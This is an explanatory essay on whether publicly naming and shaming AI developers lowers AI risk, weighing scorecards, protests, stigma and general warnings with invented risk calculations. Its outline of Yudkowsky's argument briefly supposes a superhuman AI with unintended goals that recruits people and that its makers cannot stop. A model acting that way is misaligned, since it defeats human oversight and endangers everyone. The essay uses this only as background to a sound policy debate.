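# Does publicly naming dangerous AI projects and their developers reduce AI risk?

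## What naming means and how the question arose

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to publicly name those bringing it closer. Some want to name the companies, projects and people they hold responsible and put pressure on them. Others would rather describe the danger in general terms and try to change what developers do in private, by working for them, advising them or holding closed meetings. Still others think critics should measure every developer against one published standard. They disagree mostly about whether naming a developer makes a catastrophe less likely.

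Take the sentence "an AI lab could destroy the world". It is a *generic warning*: a public statement that a kind of AI is dangerous which singles out no project, company or person. "Facebook AI Research could destroy the world" is *naming*, because the speaker publicly identifies a particular project, company, funder or person as a source of the risk. The second sentence is close to one already in print. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that limiting oneself to safe uses of AI "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". (A reader soon proposed "another AI lab" as a substitute, a suggestion that belongs with the case for general warnings.)

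Someone who works at an AI company can hear a general statement about AI labs and assume it refers to a competitor. Employees of a named company can't do that, though they can still dispute the description or complain of unfair treatment. A name also tells everyone else more. Yudkowsky used Facebook AI Research as his example of a developer that would catch up with a more careful leader, and whose own leaders "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". The words "an AI lab" convey none of that. When a company is named, reporters can call it for comment and job applicants may hesitate to join it. Naming also carries the risk of making a false claim about a specific developer, which a general remark about AI labs avoids.

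The fear behind both sentences is of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can do. In rough outline, Yudkowsky argues that nothing holds machines at the human level. The program AlphaZero, for example, surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. A system far more capable than people, with access to the Internet, could pay or persuade someone to do its physical work. If its goals differed from the ones its makers intended, they might be unable to stop it, and they would get no second attempt, because the first serious failure would kill everybody. He adds that one developer's restraint would not remove the danger, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. By his estimate, two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five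 more will be. He thinks disaster is close to certain. Few people go that far, but a much smaller chance of disaster would be enough to make the question of naming worth asking.

### Degrees and targets

The mildest form of naming is a passing mention, which uses the name as an example or a point of comparison. In March 2023, the signers of an open letter asked for a six-month moratorium on developing AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They named GPT-4 to set a threshold, and their request applied to all developers.

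A *scorecard* goes further. Its publisher names several developers and grades them all by the same criteria, so a developer stands out only by doing unusually well or badly.

A *pressure campaign* is a sustained public effort to make a named target meet a stated demand. Several protests of this general kind took place in San Francisco in 2026. In July, hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). All three are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company where protesters gather cannot always meet their demands, however. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered an October rally where activists wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and regulation by Congress. OpenAI could have frozen only its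 own development, and it could not have granted the demand for regulation. A protest outside a company may be aimed at the government, and anyone judging whether it worked needs to know which of the two it was trying to influence. Not everyone who shares the protesters' fear joins them. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

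The most extreme form is *moral stigmatization*, which means treating work on a technology, and the people who do it, as shameful. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, urged people to say what they believe about AI dangers "loudly and often". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agreed, but his reply, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, went further. It asked critics to pass moral judgment on those who lead AI companies, work in them, fund them, lobby for them or defend them on social media. He wanted critics to ostracize these people and later offer them a way back as whistleblowers. One person who replied to Miller objected to judging the people. They thought it was fine to tell a researcher "The work you're doing is evil", but a mistake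 to call the researcher evil, because that closes off communication and gradual change.

As Miller's list shows, the *target*, meaning whoever or whatever the critic names, need not be a company. It may be a single project, an executive, an employee or a funder, and each can respond in different ways. An executive can cancel a project. An employee can only refuse, leave or talk, though a company that depends on scarce experts will notice if enough of them do. A funder can withhold money before a project has any product for customers to boycott. A mistaken accusation can also harm a junior researcher more than it would a large company with lawyers and a press office.

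### The chain from naming to lower risk

For naming to reduce risk, several things have to happen in order.

1. The audience hears the message as the speaker meant it. AI researchers may instead hear "don't build Skynet", after the military AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity, and some complain that such talk costs them funding.
2. The target feels a cost, for example in recruits, customers or investors.
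3. The target changes what it does and not only what it says. A new safety pledge may end a week of bad press without altering anything that the company builds.
4. Other developers do not fill the gap. If they do, the result is *displacement*: dangerous work moves from a target that yields to another developer that does not.
5. Total risk falls, counted across all developers.

Some invented figures show how much the outcome depends on the fourth link. Suppose total risk is 100, one company accounts for 30 of it, and a campaign persuades that company to drop half of its dangerous work. If nobody takes up the abandoned work, total risk falls to 85. If rivals take up two thirds of it and are equally careful, 10 points come back and the total is 95. If the same rivals are careless enough that each piece of work carries one and a half times the risk, 15 points come back and total risk returns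 to 100, even though the campaign won its demand. If they are any more careless than that, total risk ends up higher than before the campaign.

Naming may persuade legislators to act even when it doesn't change the named developer's behavior. A law that binds every developer in a country would stop others there from taking over the work, though developers in other countries still could.

Each later section examines a link in this chain. The next three describe what supporters of each view expect of the chain. The sections on researchers and funding bodies cover whether naming reaches its audience. The histories of KAIST (a South Korean university), Project Maven (a US military AI programme) and the leading AI companies, along with studies of public shaming in other fields, provide evidence on whether naming harms the developers named, whether they change their conduct, and whether the work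 moves elsewhere. The cases in which naming made matters worse show what can happen when a link fails.

### Vicarious, 2012

The question came up years before chatbots made AI companies famous. In August 2012 a Californian start-up called Vicarious announced $15 million of new investment. Good Ventures, an investment firm founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led the round, and Founders Fund, a venture fund where Peter Thiel was a partner, also invested (Good Ventures, 2012). Vicarious wanted to build software that thinks and learns like a human, but so far it had only a system for interpreting photographs. The investors did not consider themselves reckless. Cari Tuna, president of the Good Ventures Foundation, said that it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world".

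The news alarmed some readers on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early argument about AGI took place. The opening post of *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* (2012) imagined that the deal would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, a third of which would pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic work on AGI. The poster said they were very scared and asked for ideas. Another member replied that AI-related fields already used at least 10,000 person-years a year, so the addition would be small.

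One commenter wanted to make the danger so familiar that funding an AGI project without a safety plan "would be a PR disaster for the companies doing it". Several hundred volunteers in each major city would put on business suits, cover themselves in happy-face stickers, ask passers-by whether they had seen a robot that was trying to make its owner happy, and hand out leaflets on AGI safety. Public fear would then bring regulation and scare off investors. Nobody would have to name Vicarious, because the volunteers would warn only in general terms, and whichever company ignored the warning would suffer later. A related proposal in the thread involved telling programmers about particular companies, and its author recognized that libel law could make this tricky.

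Another commenter argued that no particular group could be the right target. Somebody would probably build a dangerous AGI eventually, but any given project probably would not, and there would be little warning, because researchers who knew they were building one would stop. That left "a general strategy that can't target any specific research group", which meant spreading awareness of the risk and trying to complete a theory of safe AGI before the first AGI arrived.

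This commenter was right about Vicarious. Members writing in *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, a companion thread, already doubted that the company was aiming at AGI. By January 2015 it had raised $70 million from backers including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, according to Fortune (2015), but it never built AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist in 2012, so a campaign against the most visible AGI start-up of that summer would have targeted the wrong company. The funders were also awkward targets, because Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and a campaign to shame Vicarious's backers would have meant shaming a patron of the campaigners' own cause. But the commenter's argument depended on not knowing who would matter, and much of that is now known, as it was to the marchers who chose which offices to visit in July 2026.

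A separate difficulty, deciding which work counts as harmful, had come up on the same forum that spring, and it has eased less since then. *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012) argued that any progress that brings superintelligent AI nearer without helping to make it safe is harmful, and suggested taking this argument to funding agencies and policy makers. A reader asked where harmful AI work begins, and whether statistics or speech recognition counted. The author had no solution, and conceded that there was no natural dividing line, that even work on computer hardware might qualify, and that a researcher could therefore always answer "Why are you picking on me?" A scorecard is one attempt to meet that objection, since it rates everyone in the same line of business, though its publisher still has to decide who belongs on the list.

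### A warning that named nobody, 2023

The best-known public warning about AI names no company and proposes no policy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the companies that a campaigner would be most likely to name.

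The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. An accusation probably could not have achieved this gain, since Altman was unlikely to sign a sentence that named OpenAI as the danger.

It is less clear that the executives signed because the statement named no one. Few people at the leading companies had signed the pause letter two months earlier, and that letter didn't accuse any particular company either. It did ask for a pause, and Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the executives liked the new statement because it avoided "any concrete actions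 that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". On that reading, the demand for a pause had kept them from signing the earlier letter. Whether to name anyone is a separate choice from whether to demand anything. In October 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The text, as given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, makes this severe demand without naming anyone.

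The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the companies whose executives had signed and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". The linguist Emily Bender, who had no patience with talk of extinction, wanted much more naming of this kind. Meyer reported that she wrote that people should worry about the real harms done by "corps and the people who make them up", and not about Skynet. So people can want to hold particular companies to account without believing that AI could end the world.

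Anthropic, a developer, has also given the generic warning that critics give. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it warned in its filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Pho (2026) noted in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. A company that goes public has to tell investors about the risks it sees, so the passage is weak evidence of its motive. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's headquarters, and police arrested four for blocking the doors. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among the demonstrators. The demonstrators, who did not dispute the filing's warning, wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems.

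## The case for naming and condemning specific developers

People who want critics to name specific developers start from the premise that a warning about advanced AI in general puts no pressure on any particular company. Anthropic, for example, could warn its investors of catastrophe and go on building the technology. If the danger comes from "AI" or "the race", every participant can agree that somebody ought to stop and then wait for the others. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to halt frontier AI development. In an interview with Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), she described the usual excuse as "the Anthropic defense", the claim that a developer had to build the technology because things would have gone worse otherwise. She objects that the people who use this defense get to make up what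 would have happened if they hadn't built it.

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who asked critics to stigmatize AI developers, makes a psychological version of the same argument. He wrote that people direct moral judgments at other people, not only at runaway competition or a game in which each player's sensible move leads to a bad result for everyone. By this argument, a critic who blames the race doesn't hold anyone responsible. Miller named Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Alexandr Wang of Meta, and accused them of "buying people's souls" by paying staff enough to ignore their doubts.

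All this assumes that the people named could act differently and know they are doing harm. An Anthropic employee who replied to Miller denied knowingly doing harm. They work on making models more capable because they think this lowers the risk of extinction on balance, though they put the chance that it is a horrible mistake at around 25%. Another commenter answered that good intentions aren't enough, since somebody who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owes its customers something. The employee then agreed that it was reasonable to accuse people at major AI companies of something like negligence or willful ignorance, but wanted critics to save their condemnation for specific acts, such as a company going back on a commitment. Elmore makes that kind of charge when she says that Anthropic has twice dropped safety commitments it had published. Critics can make it without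 judging the engineers' character, though even deserved blame does no good if a competitor takes over the work.

### Whether anyone believes the warning

Nate Soares of MIRI is more concerned with being believed. He gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends were drafting it, he advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The early drafts had some force, but the legislature weakened them, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

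One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. Senator Ted Cruz described regulation as a handicap in the competition with China, and J.D. Vance described it as a gift to the big technology companies. Soares asked why people who really expected everyone to die would propose annual reports, and said that "people can often tell when you're being fishy." He admitted that he and his friend had each interpreted the same events to fit what they already thought. Another commenter doubted that a stronger bill would have won anyone over, least of all the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the weak one.

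Soares has somewhat better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recalls that they asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it privately, and so did most people who work in AI. This suggests that a blunt message can get a respectful hearing from serious people, but it is weak evidence about the wider public. The LessWrong member who selected the post for special attention found the evidence only moderately convincing, because authors work hard to get strong blurbs.

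Miller argues for condemning the people who cause the danger as well as the danger itself. He wrote that when somebody threatens your children, you denounce that person and rally others against them, and that if you don't, normal people conclude the threat wasn't real. He thinks AI safety advocates hold back because the people they would have to denounce are their friends, housemates and neighbors.

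He may be right about the friends, but Soares's case for candor doesn't support going that far. In a footnote, Soares says that by courage he means plainly naming what you think the real problem is, and that you can do this while politely telling a senator he needn't agree. In one of his model statements, an imaginary developer says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that he would like every AI company to shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next developer would. Soares calls the action perhaps a bit cowardly and the statement courageous. By that standard, an Anthropic employee could show courage without resigning.

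When the comments turned to whether people at AI companies are evil, Soares, who was moderating, called the question a "controversy attractor" and encouraged people to resist it. He did accept a narrower question as relevant, which was whether people who privately think the work is evil but are too embarrassed to use the word lack courage. Perhaps they do, but that criticism applies only to people who already believe the accusation, and many who fear AI as much as Miller does don't believe it. One of them, who had protested outside the companies, believes that most people working at the big AI companies are contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history". He still wouldn't call them all evil, partly because someone who gets that wrong can't just say "oops". He clearly doesn't treat the builders as respectable, so a critic can apparently pass Miller's test of sincerity by condemning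 the work without calling everyone who does it evil.

Another participant argued that the public listened to climatologists about global warming and to doctors about cigarettes. The corresponding experts on AI are leading AI scientists and even the heads of AI companies, so "we may depend on our good relations with them". This is awkward for Soares as well, because he advises asking dismissive listeners what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and the lab heads don't.

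Miller argued that polls show most people worry about AI, and that they only need to learn they are the majority. Someone else pointed out that the public doesn't trust the chief executives to act responsibly. That's a fair point, but people can still believe a tobacco executive who admits that cigarettes kill, because he has no reason to say it, and calling him wicked doesn't make the admission less credible. Condemnation would do damage if it made scientists and executives stop admitting the danger. But Miller says Altman has already begun to play down risks he used to acknowledge, so critics who hold back can't count on such admissions continuing either.

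### What a company's name conveys

A critic can want a developer named because the name is informative, without being angry at anyone. In the 2022 LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's wording, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern answered that "another AI lab" and "Facebook AI Research" mean different things. Gwern described Facebook AI Research as a perpetual runner-up with a grudge against the rivals who had poached its people and beaten it to results. Gwern also said that it had little commitment to safety and that its owner liked to release technology quickly.

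Together these facts suggest a route to disaster. DeepMind or another leading developer builds an AGI that doesn't fail at once, and its safety board keeps the system under control despite commercial pressure. Mark Zuckerberg thinks the leader is being too cautious and orders his researchers to copy the system and overtake it. Nobody inside Facebook can stop him, because he is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. His researchers succeed, because knowing that something is possible tends to reveal how it was done, and then their copy goes wrong. This scenario no longer fits if Yudkowsky's sentence names OpenAI or Nvidia instead. Gwern thought it would be absurd even to try to discuss some matters without naming the developers, such as the rivalry between DeepMind and Google Brain, which were then separate AI groups under the same parent company.

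The substitute phrase isn't neutral either. *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, objected that the word "labs" makes profit-seeking companies sound like "harmless groups" extending human knowledge. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI risk.)

Gwern's argument depends on the audience knowing the history. Gwern needed a long paragraph to explain the name, and admitted that an outsider would probably still miss much of it. Without that paragraph, a newcomer learns only that Yudkowsky dislikes Facebook. Descriptions of companies also go out of date. In 2022 Gwern could quote Yann LeCun, Facebook's best-known AI scientist, saying that there is no such thing as artificial general intelligence. By 2025, as a commenter under Soares's post noted, Zuckerberg had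 started "Superintelligence Labs". The company had gone from scoffing at the goal to announcing it, so anyone relying on the old description would have misjudged it. This is a good argument for giving names together with reasons and rechecking those reasons from time to time, but it doesn't support shaming anybody.

### Whether developers would read it

One reader in the 2022 thread wanted to leave out company names, worried that researchers would react emotionally and stop listening. Another commenter replied that this had the problem backwards, because many researchers "literally have no idea that anyone thinks what they are doing is bad". Facebook AI Research was then working hard to openly share its language model OPT, and the public response was overwhelmingly favorable. The commenter thought sharing it was really bad and wanted the researchers to at least glance at the arguments against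 it. An argument that includes "you personally" is harder to skip, because people notice writing that mentions them.

The commenter admitted having no data. Another participant imagined Facebook's staff finding a jumble of Yudkowsky's paragraphs, deciding it looked crazy, and passing it to management as a public relations problem. In both scenarios, someone at Facebook reads the criticism, but what happens next differs.

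The argument over Miller's plea provides one small piece of evidence about how AI company staff respond to condemnation. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), follows the forum to hear from people who disagree with him, and he had preordered Soares's book. One commenter had compared the careerism of AI company staff with that of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps. Barak, who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, commented that the thread did not motivate him to interact with people who held such positions. He had read the criticism, as the argument from reach predicts, but it made him less willing to talk. However, he is a single reader who was already interested in the risk, and the Nazi comparison offended him far more than naming his company would have.

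The argument that naming developers reaches people who haven't heard about the danger is also weaker than it was. In 2022, a researcher at a large AI company could plausibly never have heard that the work might kill people. The following year, the heads of three leading developers signed a statement about extinction risk. Miller condemns their employees because, he says, most of them have heard the arguments and carry on anyway, so he can't also claim that they need to be told. The argument now applies better to people further from the debate, such as engineers at smaller companies, suppliers and investors, but they have less reason to feel guilty because nobody has told them yet.

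### How stigma would work

None of these arguments shows that making AI work shameful would slow it down. Miller set out his theory that it probably would in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). He took no position there on whether such a backlash would be good, but two years later he was calling for one.

The first argument is that condemnation would make it harder for AI developers to recruit and keep staff. Miller argues that AI researchers are used to prestige and have never had to learn to live without it. They could earn similar money in cybersecurity or computer games, so he expects many would leave if friends and relatives began to treat AI as a disgraceful career. In a reply to Elmore in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a former OpenAI employee described social pressure working in the opposite direction. The employee wrote that the companies had made it "cool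 to race forward" and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone, and that this influenced even people who thought they were immune.

However, shaming works only if the target cares what the audience thinks. Miller's critics said that developers mostly mix with other developers and can ignore strangers. He wants everyone who knows an AGI developer personally to take part, but this relies on the same friends and housemates he complains are reluctant. He also says that fields with a bad name, such as research on race differences, end up full of stubborn people who don't mind hostility. If this happened in AI, the most conscientious researchers would leave first.

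Naming might affect the morale of employees who stay, as in the case of Elmore's best-known target, Joe Carlsmith. In November 2025 Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He explained his doubts at length and wrote that companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore's entire comment was "Sellout". She told Shapira that Carlsmith was much loved among effective altruists, so hiring him had reassured other Anthropic employees that they were right to be there, and her comment had attacked that reassurance. She suspects that the company sometimes takes a public position on safety to calm its own staff.

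That is a guess about other people's motives. The only recorded change of mind was that of a bystander, the interviewer in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* (2025), who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and began to wonder whether this was too forgiving. Carlsmith took the job. Shapira suggested a more specific request, that people with offers from Anthropic accept only if they may say publicly, as employees, that somebody should stop the company. He thought this might work a little like a union if enough of them insisted together. Unlike calling someone a "sellout", it would also give them a clear next step.

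Miller expects investors to turn against AI developers too. He argues that moral disgust spreads by contact, so a small AI unit could taint a whole corporation. Fund managers would stop listing the company as an ethical investment, its share price would fall, and shareholders would demand that it sell or close the unit. Suppliers might also refuse its business. Miller allowed twenty years for this, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong, but so far investors have been putting money into AI companies. Shapira put Anthropic's value at more than a trillion dollars when he spoke to Elmore in 2026.

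The political part of the theory seems the most plausible. Miller points out that governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the First World War because the public already found them revolting, and that many American states loosened their cannabis laws as disapproval faded. He thinks police and officials will enforce a ban against rich people with every reason to evade it only if they believe the ban is right. But the public was revolted by mustard gas itself, and that revulsion didn't depend on condemning particular chemists. Miller also calls it "the open question" whether people can organize moral condemnation across the whole world, which a global ban would require.

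Campaigners also have to decide whom to shame. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, supports a stigma on people responsible for building AGI, but he objected when Miller extended it to everyone "associated with" the work, since that could include people trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a post on the EA Forum, criticized effective altruists for their dealings with AI companies, and one reader who donates to PauseAI objected to being lumped in with the developers. Another commenter quoted a survey in which 60% of the forum's users wanted AGI never to be built, or a pause either now or after some trigger, and only 5% wanted to speed it up, so a campaigner who condemns that whole community is mostly condemning people who agree with her. Friendship can also distort the choice. Shapira invests in AI companies and praises their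 products, and when he asked Elmore whether she had spared him because they had known each other for a few years, she said that it could be.

### Public pressure beside private influence

In 2023 Elmore had made a broader argument on the EA Forum that doesn't depend on shaming anybody. It was that people worried about AI had put nearly all their effort into private influence, the "inside game", and had neglected the "outside game" of protests, petitions and voters. This made sense while the public thought of AI risk as science fiction. By August 2023, though, 82% of American adults in one poll had said that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and hardly anyone was organizing the public.

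She thought that the two approaches help each other. A company has little reason to let outsiders test its models if it can refuse without consequences. Under enough public pressure, she wrote, the companies "might be begging" the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, to evaluate their work. Radical demands also make moderate ones look reasonable, as she believed had happened in campaigns for farm animals. Regulation would also help by causing delays. Federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete the environmental assessments that American law requires before certain construction projects, and she would have welcomed a similar delay in AI. She also warned against relying on private influence alone. Outsiders struggle to understand why anyone would help build a dangerous technology to protect people from it, and advisers who depend on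 a company for access or a salary may start to adopt its views.

The argument depends on companies being able to tell the moderates from the radicals. If executives treat them all as one hostile movement, a protest outside a company could make its executives less willing to listen to moderates inside it. Elmore thought this had become less likely as more people joined the debate with opinions of their own. She was more worried about party politics. If Donald Trump announced that he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight.

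It is a good case for public pressure, but it doesn't settle whether the pressure should name anyone. The slogan she recommended, "Pause AI", is a demand on every developer. She has since also called out individuals who join AI companies, but by 2026 she had moved from San Francisco to Washington, and her organization had shifted some of its effort from protests at company offices to helping voters talk to their representatives.

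## The case for general warnings and private influence

People who prefer general warnings often agree with Elmore and Soares about the danger, but they disagree about what happens after a critic names somebody. They expect the people named to stop listening, careful companies to slow down while careless ones carry on, and executives to learn to keep their fears to themselves. They also expect safety researchers to lose the trust of the managers and officials they advise.

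### Whether people who feel accused stop listening

In 2022, a LessWrong member proposed replacing "Facebook AI Research" with "another AI lab" in a sentence by Yudkowsky. The change keeps the sentence's logic but removes the name, which a Facebook researcher might take personally and refuse to read past.

This case is stronger than it may look, because nobody can make Facebook's AI safer without the people who build it, and a writer who wants to persuade them seems to give up very little by leaving out one name. If so, even a small chance of losing those readers is reason enough to leave it out. Gwern disputed that the omission gives up so little, replying that the name carried information the substitute lacked. Another member added that a critic who attacks a big brand gets drawn into that company's existing conflicts with its rivals, usually without knowing what they are.

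Two other replies criticized the rule itself. One reader called it a solution to a problem that didn't exist, since nobody had shown that people were harassing AI labs or researchers. Another pointed out that LessWrong's members mostly discuss AI companies because they fear AI will kill everyone, so any mention of a company there sounds adversarial, and a consistent rule would have to keep names out of nearly every discussion of AI. This second reply points to a weakness in the proposal, because the substitute sentence still describes somebody destroying the world, and that could now be any lab, including the careful ones Yudkowsky was contrasting with Facebook. A writer worried about giving offense would do better to change the verb than to remove the company's name.

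*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, gives a fuller account of how hostile talk could do harm. If two groups each believe that the other wants to destroy them, they stop looking for arrangements that would benefit both, and they are quicker to attack. Telling them that they are enemies therefore makes conflict more likely, even if it is true. The post describes a scale that runs from declining to say whether two leaders hate each other to telling one of them on social media that they do. Its public example is a message in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The post reports the same habit in many private conversations but leaves them out because publishing them would be impolite, so its case against stirring up enmity still relied on naming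 someone to show that the problem was real.

Some commenters answered that hostility is often already one-sided, and that the side that hasn't noticed is worse off for staying friendly. The better reply was about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose relationship one commenter thought had obviously gone beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers hold summits and experts write plans assuming that the heads of AI companies can work together at least as well as other executives. If people who know better keep quiet to preserve good relations, those plans rest on a false assumption.

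Another commenter, like one of Miller's critics, wanted people to condemn the work, not the worker, and warned that someone called a murderer may decide he has nothing left to lose. People can follow that advice and still name the company. Nobody in either discussion had measured how researchers react, but their reasons count mostly against insults and guesses about motive, and much less against naming projects and developers.

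### Shaming the companies that can feel shame

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a more serious argument in August 2022. He argued that if people worried about AI campaigned to shame the companies developing it, as others have done with oil companies, they would do most harm to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People with safety concerns had helped to found all three, and their staff mixed with safety advocates and took the arguments seriously. If their leaders had second thoughts, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook and Salesforce. Alexander asked whether his readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. He said he had made up the years and that a thirty-year delay might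 change the answer.

This is a form of displacement that can happen even when the campaigner doesn't pick the wrong target. A critic who condemns every AI company equally still does the most damage to the companies that listen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful developers have a 60% chance of building AGI first, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. Careless developers have the other 40%, and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are first. Total risk is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 18%. Now suppose a campaign makes the careful developers hesitate, so that the two groups swap chances of being first, but each group remains as dangerous as before. Total risk rises to 22%.

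| Invented case | Careful: first / catastrophe | Careless: first / catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 60% / 10% | 40% / 30% | 18% |
| Only the chances of being first change | 40% / 10% | 60% / 30% | 22% |
| Careless developers also become safer | 40% / 10% | 60% / 23% | about 18% |
| Careful developers also become perfectly safe | 40% / 0% | 60% / 30% | 18% |
| Delay makes both groups safer by about a fifth | 40% / 8% | 60% / 25% | about 18% |

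The campaign could return the overall risk to 18% by cutting the careless developers' risk from 30% to about 23%. Reforming the careful developers instead would be less effective, because they now build AGI first less often and would have to become perfectly safe to achieve the same result. A delay could also return the risk to 18% if researchers used the extra years to make everybody's AI about a fifth less likely to cause a catastrophe. To be worth running, a campaign has to reduce the risk below the original 18% or avoid shifting the lead to careless developers in the first place.

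The size of the loss depends on how much safer the careful developers are. If their chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 10%, the same swap raises total risk by only one point, from 27% to 28%. Alexander himself doubted that Anthropic would stay careful for long. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He may be wrong, and a resigning employee isn't a neutral judge. But anyone who uses the displacement argument to protect a particular company needs to show that it is still much safer than whoever would replace it.

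The most thorough reply came from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) questions whether developers are in a race at all, in the sense that each does best by going faster whatever the others do. In the simplest version of her game, two players each own ten units of wealth, and building a weapon costs one. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has and ends up nine units richer. Building is always the better choice, so both build, and each ends up one unit poorer than if neither had.

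She then supposed that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average. If both build, each loses six, and a player who holds back while the other builds loses ten. Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the other does. Two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither has a reason to change course.

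By the same arithmetic, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%. The careless developers in the worked example, with a 30% chance, would still race. But Grace noted that the stakes in her game are arbitrary, and that the harm from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If a disaster means losing fifty units instead of ten, the threshold drops to 15%, and those developers would hold back as long as they expected others to. Their choice depends on what they believe about the danger, so a campaign that convinced them of it could slow them too. The companies Alexander had in mind, though, didn't believe in the danger. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg calling warnings about extinction "irresponsible".

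Grace also modeled safety research that one developer does and another can use. In one of her examples, a rival puts all its effort into making AI more powerful, and half of any safety work you do also makes the rival safer. If you work only on safety, your chance of being first falls from 50% to nothing. That is still the better choice in her model, because the rival then wins with a system halfway to being fully safe, which is worth more than your own chance of winning with an unsafe one. She thought her models probably weren't very good, and the one-half is an assumption. Still, they suggest how a campaign could bring the 30% down to 23%. It could demand that a careful company publish its safety methods, which could make its careless rivals safer. Demanding only that the company stop would leave those rivals as dangerous as before.

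The displacement objection applies to a general warning that leads to a national law, just as it does to a campaign against one company. Alexander preferred regulation to shaming, and was even willing to accept rules written with the help of the big companies, but he admitted that American rules wouldn't bind China. Four years later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the same reason for refusing any pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Grace had already argued that if the United States would slow down but for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

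### When candor becomes ammunition

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a public commitment to a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by an AI model (Anthropic, 2023). The following month a new group called Control AI began campaigning against such policies because it feared that governments would endorse them at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that these policies would have let companies make AI more powerful "without limits or guardrails".

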